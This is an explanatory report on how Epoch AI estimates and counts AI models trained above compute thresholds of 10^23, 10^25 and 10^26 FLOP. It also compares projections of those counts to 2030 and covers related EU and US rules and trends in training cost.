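# Epoch AI's counts of AI models above training-compute thresholds

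## What Epoch AI counts and how it estimates training compute

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. It collects public data on AI models, chips and data centres, and uses them to forecast how AI will develop. Its database had more than 3,700 AI models in late November 2026, according to its *AI scaling* page, the oldest dating from 1950. Where it can, Epoch AI records how much computation was used to train each model, so anyone can count the models above a given level. These counts matter for policy because lawmakers in the EU and the US have set fixed levels of computation to decide which AI developers must meet extra obligations.

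Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

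### Why laws refer to compute, and at which levels

Regulators mostly worry about what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. However, a developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run from the size of the model and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler give this as one of the main reasons for using compute thresholds. Another is that compute correlates with ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to come with greater ability. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute was used. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, because they consider it a crude proxy for risk.

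A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. Three levels come up again and again.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developers' duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU amended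 the Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The threshold itself may change. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help determine which models are "general-purpose". A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model counts even below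 10^23.

In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models above that threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a frontier AI law that the governor signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

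### Estimating a model's compute

Developers usually don't publish a model's training compute, but sometimes they do. The startup Inflection, for example, announced that training its Inflection-2 model took 10^25 FLOP. *Records*, a page of the documentation for Epoch AI's database, shows a training compute value for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%). Many of those values are Epoch AI's own estimates.

If the developer has disclosed the size of the model and of its training data, the institute counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much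 arithmetic as the forward pass, so 4 FLOP more. The total gives a widely used rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters would reach the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

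If a developer trains on the same data several times, the formula counts each pass. For models with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network handles any given token, the formula includes only the active parameters. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's documentation, states that the institute does not adjust for numerical precision. Developers can train with less precise numbers, which require fewer resources to process, but Epoch AI counts an operation on them the same as any other.

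When Epoch AI knows more about the chips than about the model, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation in large training runs is typically only 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips. A V100 can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s and Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 0.3, so its estimate was 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Developers rarely report utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

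Epoch AI used both methods for Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model with unusually good documentation. Its record for the model lists 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the chip hours and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the formula. This gap of about 9% is small next to the other uncertainties in the database, which suggests that the direct methods work well when disclosure is good.

Many of the largest models come with no such details, so Epoch AI has to use whatever it can find. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by the price that a cloud company charges for chips. Inflection said that its later model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, just under the EU's line. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that the new model outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute. This is a sensible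 guess, but it moved the model across the EU's line.

For language models with even less disclosure, Epoch AI imputes the training compute from the model's test scores. It gathers results on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, which are exam-style question sets, for models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates. This method gave 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had one outside check on that estimate, because Anthropic's chief executive had said the model cost "a few $10M's to train".

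Video generators lack standard benchmarks, so there is even less evidence for estimating their training compute. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its Movie Gen. Epoch AI listed OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 as probably above 10^25 because people preferred their output and both companies had plenty of chips, but it didn't give a number for either model.

### How large the errors are

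Epoch AI grades each record by how far off it could be. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" value within a factor of about 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges have been 90% intervals since June 2024, meaning about 90% of values should fall within them. The grade applies to the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), which is usually compute.

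These bands are wide compared with the gaps between legal thresholds, which are a factor of 10 or 100. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 to illustrate the Speculative grade, which, taken literally, means an interval from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. That interval includes both the EU's and California's thresholds. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since the grades are coarse and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 gives GPT-4 the milder label "low-precision". Still, six models on that list have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less. Unless the developer reported the number, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 leaves open whether such a model is above 10^25. Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate list of models that it believes are under 10^25 but cannot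 rule out being above it.

Imputation is the one method whose accuracy the institute has measured directly. It took models with known compute, left some out, fitted the curves to the rest and checked what the curves implied for the missing ones. On average the estimate was off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI published these examples:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
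|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
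| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but imputation put it above. The same happened to the middle Llama 3 model when the institute left out the whole Llama 3 family. So two of the seven estimates were wrongly above the threshold, which would have inflated the count.

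Seven comparisons are too few to establish a bias, but there is reason to expect one because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A new model can therefore match the scores of an older one that used more compute, and a curve fitted to older models will then overestimate the new model's compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It decided not to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was imputing.

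Training compute is harder to estimate for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early example o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, which is not training compute, so a curve fitted to models that answer straight away would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI therefore gives no number for o1. It argues that OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25, and that OpenAI had enough chips for a run of that size. This argument may well be enough to place o1 above 10^25, but it would not help much in deciding whether a model had passed 10^26, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

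### What counts as one model

A count also depends on what is treated as a separate model, since developers release a large model in many versions and other people modify it further. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts new training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its existing model V3 further, so V3 and R1 count as one. Epoch AI also leaves out the many fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B, which were adapted with a comparatively small amount of extra training, because they are numerous and hard to track. It acknowledges that some of them could be significant in their own right.

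The rule is harder to apply when a developer doesn't explain where a model came from. The list of models above 10^25 has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although OpenAI may have built o1 or o3 on a base model already on the list.

The EU treats modified models differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another company retrains it with a further 8 × 10^24. That is 40% of the original, so the EU would treat the second company as the provider of a new model, while Epoch AI would treat the result as a variant of a model it had already counted. The second company often will not know the original figure. If the original model has systemic risk, the company can then use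 a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the one-third rule does not cover the original developer's own modifications. DeepSeek made both V3 and R1, so R1 would not become a new model under this rule either. The Commission also expects other developers to cross the one-third mark only in exceptional cases, so for now the two approaches probably give similar totals.

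Definitions of training compute also differ in what they include. Heim and Koessler point out that the AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in a model's cumulative compute. They would rather count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Those figures predate o1, and training a model to reason can add much more. Epoch AI's documentation is not entirely clear about whether fine-tuning counts. One page defines training compute as the main run plus fine-tuning, while another lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

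Epoch AI also cannot count a model that nobody has announced. Its staff follow company announcements, benchmark leaderboards and the model repository Hugging Face, and they have run web searches in 15 languages besides English. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) write in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that they do not know how many large models laboratories may have built in secret. Epoch AI thinks the very largest models of any period are likely to become public. But laboratories announce models some time after training ends, so the most recent part of any count will tend to be too low.

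Epoch AI also publishes figures for several easily confused subsets of the database. "Large-scale" models are those above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. "Notable" models are those that advanced the state of the art, have more than a million monthly users, cost a lot to train, or have many citations or comparable historical importance. The citation requirement is 5,000 on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page but 1,000 in its description alongside the data. A model that meets none of these criteria can still be large-scale, so a count of notable models above 10^23 FLOP will miss it. This matters less at the highest compute levels, because a very expensive model is notable on cost alone.

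"Frontier" models are those with the most training compute at the time of their release, so the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top 10, but the database's field guide uses the top 5. The projections of future model counts instead include every notable model with more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run so far.

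## How many models pass each level, and how many are projected

### Counts up to 2026

Epoch AI published its first count of models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024. Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 and listed another 86 that might be above the level but whose developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. Of the 81, 69 were language models, 43 came from organisations in the United States and 19 from organisations in China. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP. *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student project and a weaker source, reports about 491 rows in Epoch AI's downloadable file of large-scale models as of April 2026 or shortly before.

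Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) continues the series to September 2026 but splits it by country. A model whose authors work in two countries counts once for each, so adding up the country counts would overstate the total.

The April 2024 report's summary gives 11 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020, but its main text gives two, which is almost certainly right. Rahman and colleagues name DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models above this level, followed by Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. They also count 21 releases in 2022 and 42 in 2023, which leaves 18 of the 81 models for all other years. If 11 of those were from 2020 and two from 2017, only five would remain for 2021 and early 2024 together, which doesn't fit the steep growth they describe. Kumar and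 Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also found two in Epoch AI's data for 2020.

Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's counts of models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk: 24 at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. Epoch AI's published list has 33 models, and its separate list of doubtful cases has 22. The published list ends in mid-2025, so its count is not current. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

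Even the mid-2025 count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 entries "high-precision", and eight have no numerical estimate. Excluding those eight would lower the count to 25, and adding all 22 doubtful models to the 33 would raise it to 55.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26. The only other model above 10^26 on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI listed it at 1.5 × 10^26, but thought that anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was likely. xAI's Grok 4 came later, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run. At least three models therefore have published estimates above 10^26, though Claude Opus 4 may actually fall below it.

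### How Epoch AI projects the counts

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass each level up to 2030. It began with the largest training run of each year, which depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing speed a dollar buys (price-performance) and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025 the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip cost roughly $24,000–48,000, including its share of servers and networking, so at $36,000 each a developer could buy about 83,000. If the chips have a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and achieve 40% of it for 100 days, the run comes to:

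83,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This is fairly close to the estimate for Grok-3, whose cluster cost about $4 billion. In the median scenario, spending then roughly triples each year, price-performance improves by 1.3x, and runs get about 13% longer. Epoch AI chose the spending trend so that the three trends combined match the historical growth in compute for the largest runs, about 4.6x a year.

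To estimate how much compute the other models get, Epoch AI took the notable models of 2010–2024 and expressed the compute of each as a fraction of the largest run of its time. A few models were close to the largest run, and many were far below it. Epoch AI assumed that future models would follow the same distribution, but adjusted the number near the frontier (above 10% of the largest run so far).

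It then extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18% a year in the median scenario. For each future year, a program draws that many models at random from the distribution, counts how many exceed each level and adds them to the running total.

In this projection, the number of models above a fixed level grows faster over time, mainly because the largest training runs move further above that level. When the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, a model needs a tenth of that compute to pass 10^26. A year later, when the largest run uses 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a model needs only about 2% of the largest run's compute, and many more developers can afford that.

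Epoch AI ran the model for three scenarios. In its report, "by 2027" means by the start of 2027, and the last two rows of the table use the same convention.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
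| Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, so developers finish the clusters they are already building and then build no larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and dozens of models each year use nearly as much compute as that year's largest training run. The median scenario continues past trends and has more than 100 models above 10^27 by the start of 2030. The first model above 10^28 arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

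The scenarios rest partly on judgement. Epoch AI compared its assumptions with forecasts from 13 of its staff, and set the number of near-frontier models in the aggressive scenario mainly to match an earlier staff forecast. The range from 10 to 80 therefore covers outcomes that Epoch AI found plausible, with no stated probability. Epoch AI publishes 80% intervals around each scenario, but these leave out uncertainty about spending and the number of models.

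All of these figures cover notable models only, so they miss more models at levels further below the largest training run. Of the 324 or more models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 were notable, and Epoch AI had specific compute estimates for 84 of those. Epoch AI warns that for levels 100 to 1,000 times below the largest run, the true total could be four or more times its projection. If the largest run keeps growing at the historical rate, 10^26 FLOP will be in that range by about 2030, so the projected 235 is probably too low as a count of all models.

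### Checks on the projection

Epoch AI tested which assumptions matter most by moving one input at a time between its extremes and recounting the models above 10^26. The number of models near the frontier strongly affects the count in the first years, but much less by 2030, because 10^26 is by then an ordinary amount of compute. The total number of models and the distribution of compute matter throughout. For example, the 2010 and 2017 distributions have very different shapes, and swapping one for the other changes the count by up to a factor of 2. Spending matters less than these, and price-performance and the length of runs hardly matter.

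Epoch AI also checked whether there would be enough electricity. It added up the compute of all projected models and calculated how many chips would have to run all year to supply it. In the median scenario, this total is about five times the compute of the largest run. In early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios, the power needed in 2030 was unreasonably high. Epoch AI therefore lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

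After the change, training in the median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI expected AI data centres worldwide to have about 100 gigawatts by then, so this seems feasible. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely, so I read the 528 models as an outer limit. Power does not rule out the aggressive figure for the start of 2027, however, because that scenario needs only about 5 gigawatts in 2026 and AI data centres already had an estimated 11 gigawatts in 2024.

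Epoch AI also tested the method on past years. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high levels in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019. These errors are small for a level that dozens of models pass each year, but not for 10^26, where the median scenario has only about 20 new models in 2026. The test also didn't cover the whole method, because Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, price-performance and the length of runs.

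### A second forecast

A month before Epoch AI, Kumar and Manning published a forecast that starts from the total compute available for AI. They expected this total to grow by about 4.1x a year and assumed that developers would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models based on past years. In 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of 10 used most of the rest. They assumed that the largest model would use roughly 5–50% of each year's training compute. Their program then adds random models of each size until it uses up the compute for that size.

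Kumar and Manning count models up to the end of each year. Epoch AI's figure for "2027" therefore belongs next to their figure for 2026:

| Up to the end of | Epoch AI, above 10^26 (median scenario) | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 (90% interval) | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) | 45 (32–64) |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) |
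| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) | 117 (76–201) |
| 2028 | – | 81 (45–148) | 165 (103–306) |
| 2029 | 235 | – | – |

Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 "by 2028", meaning the end of 2027, while Kumar and Manning project 81 a year later, "by the end of 2028". For the end of 2027, Epoch AI's figure is 70% higher than theirs. Part of the reason is probably that Kumar and Manning project slower growth in total compute and a smaller share of it going to training from 2027.

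The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but they are not independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's data on notable models. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, which includes those years.

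Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date, their median forecast is 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. The median is 6–8 a year for a threshold at about a third of the largest run, and 20–24 for one at about a thirtieth. The forecast number stays roughly constant from year to year because the threshold rises as training compute grows. The number is still uncertain. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

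### The projections against the end of 2026

At 10^25 FLOP, the forecasts were consistent with Epoch AI's count when the data ended in mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's list had 33 at the midpoint of that year.

In the median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Three or so models have published estimates above that threshold, which is fewer than in even the conservative scenario, but missing data could explain most of the gap. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the models in Our World in Data's chart of training compute have no estimate, and that the missing ones are mostly frontier models. Almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough estimate, and none of the leading models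 Ritchie charts has a figure from its developer.

This problem particularly affects the projection, because Epoch AI based it on the number of notable models with known compute. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run had known compute. If developers disclose less than they used to, the recorded count will fall below the projection even if the true count matches it.

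Anthropic released one piece of direct evidence in December 2026. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company said that most of its frontier models had used at most 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many had used considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

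This suggests that several leading models one might have counted should be left out. It also weakens the case for placing models with undisclosed compute above a level because they perform well, as Epoch AI has sometimes done. Some of the Claude models in question advanced the state of the art with less than a quarter of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3.

The inputs to the projection are easier to check than the count, and the evidence from them is mixed. Spending has kept up with the projection. The median scenario implies that the largest cluster will cost very roughly $27 billion by the start of 2027. In September 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, had capital costs of about $35 billion, though that probably includes buildings and power equipment, which the projection leaves out. The site has the computing power of about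 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days, so a shortage of chips at the leading companies would not explain a low count.

Developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. In the median scenario, the number grows by 18% a year. Some of the fall may be due to a delay in the data, since a model can take years to collect enough citations to count as notable. Stanford HAI also found that a small number of organisations increasingly dominate the frontier, which is closer to the conservative scenario. The early counts at 10^26 depend most on the number of models near the frontier.

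Developers also had a reason to delay very large training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that companies first put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

The number of notable models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 will more likely than not be below 30, but there is too little evidence to say whether it will be nearer 10 or 25. The companies could settle this by publishing their training compute. Ritchie points out that they already have to calculate it for regulators, so they could release the figures immediately.

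## How fast training compute grows and each level gets cheaper

Epoch AI's projections depend mainly on how fast the compute used in the largest training runs grows, which is about 5x a year. This trend is easy to confuse with two others that are also expressed as yearly multiples. A dollar buys about 1.5x more computing speed each year, so any fixed number of FLOP gets cheaper. Developers also need about 3x less compute each year to reach the same ability, because their methods and data improve.

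### The largest runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x), a total increase of about 10,000x, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Frontier models here are those that were among the five largest when released. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were similar. In 2022 it found growth of about 4x a year since 2010, and it later recommended 4–5x as a summary of the trend.

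Developers increased training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Epoch AI found that from 2018 on, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Extra chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. These rates multiply to 3.6x a year, below the 4.2x growth in total compute in the same data, because many models lack a figure for at least one of the three. For the models that have all three, the product grew 4.3x a year.

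Training costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. The dashboard gives cost growth of 3.5x a year, which fits the other figures because 3.5 times as much money, spent on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar, buys 5.2 times as much compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an older figure, still in use, of 2.4x a year since 2016. For recent language models 3.5x is more plausible, since 2.4x would fit with 5x growth in compute only if chip performance per dollar doubled every year.

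The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $500 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4 and $2 million for GPT-3. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew 3.9x a year between the two, a little below the trend. If the largest run had grown 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Nobody has announced a run close to that size.

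Enough chips exist for a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. By November 2026 the largest known data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated capacity equal to that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could complete such a run in about 100 days. Developers disclose so little that a run of this size could have happened without outsiders knowing.

Growth in compute paused in 2025 for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Later stages of training include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and has produced the reasoning models.

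Transformer attributes this to a chip shortage and a cheaper alternative, reinforcement learning. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would probably have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning gave comparable improvements for a small fraction of the cost, but companies then expanded it so quickly that its cost began to approach that of pretraining, which made large pretraining runs more attractive again. In late 2025, Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

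Runs also cannot keep getting longer. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a run of T years has to start T years before that date, with the chips and methods available then. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and methods improve 3x, for a combined 4.05x. The benefit of the run is then proportional to T / 4.05^T, which is highest at T = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the run would take longer than that, the developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods.

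Training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, so Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in the compute used by the largest runs would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster. The limit would affect the projections to 2030 less than a continuation of the historical trend, because the projections already assume that runs get only 13% longer each year.

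The supply of chips is another constraint. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while because no developer uses most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But if the compute used by the largest runs grows 5x a year, their share of new chips roughly doubles each year, which can't continue for long.

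### The price of a fixed number of FLOP

The cost of reaching a given level follows from the speed and price of the chips:

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation) × price per second

Take an H100 with a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, and assume a rental price of $2 an hour. The chip then performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours and costs $140,000. Costs for the higher levels scale in proportion:

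| Level (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a month | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 100 | $140,000 | $100,000 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | $14 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | $140 million | $100 million |

The $2 is a round number, and at $3 every cost in that column would be 50% higher. The last column provides a check that doesn't depend on the $2 figure, dividing Epoch AI's estimated cost of Grok 4 by the model's compute. Its results are about 30% lower. The same division gives about $19 million per 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, $13 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $6 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google designs its own chips, which probably explains some of its lower cost. Small companies may pay more. The AI startup Magic reports spending about $0.5 million on a run with half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly $320,000 per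 10^23 FLOP.

These costs fall as chips improve. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the total computing speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. At that rate, the cost of a fixed number of FLOP falls tenfold in about 5.8 years, or 4.5 to 7.5 years across the interval. In the example, 10^26 FLOP would cost $14 million by late 2032.

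Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one such jump are a weak basis for a forecast to 2032. Epoch AI also used purchase prices rather than rental prices, which can rise when chips are scarce even while new chips offer better value.

Training at lower numerical precision could make the price fall faster than this. Epoch AI's price-performance measure weights each operation by its number of bits, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones scores the same at either precision. Its estimates of training compute, however, count both kinds of operation equally. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach 10^26 FLOP for perhaps half the money on the same chips.

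The formula covers only the final training run, but developers also spend a lot on other things. Cottier and colleagues found that staff and chips were among the largest expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini. Developers also run many experiments before they commit to a large run, and some large runs disappoint. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That includes the cost of serving customers, but it would pay for about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

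A newcomer would also have to find the chips, whatever they cost per hour. Renting 100 H100s for a month is easy enough, but a 10^26 run in the same time takes 100,000 of them, connected well enough to train one model.

### The compute needed for a fixed ability

Algorithmic progress lets developers match an older model with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates the saving at about 3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2x to 6x. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also estimated about 3x a year, based on how fast the price of running a model with a given benchmark score fell after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

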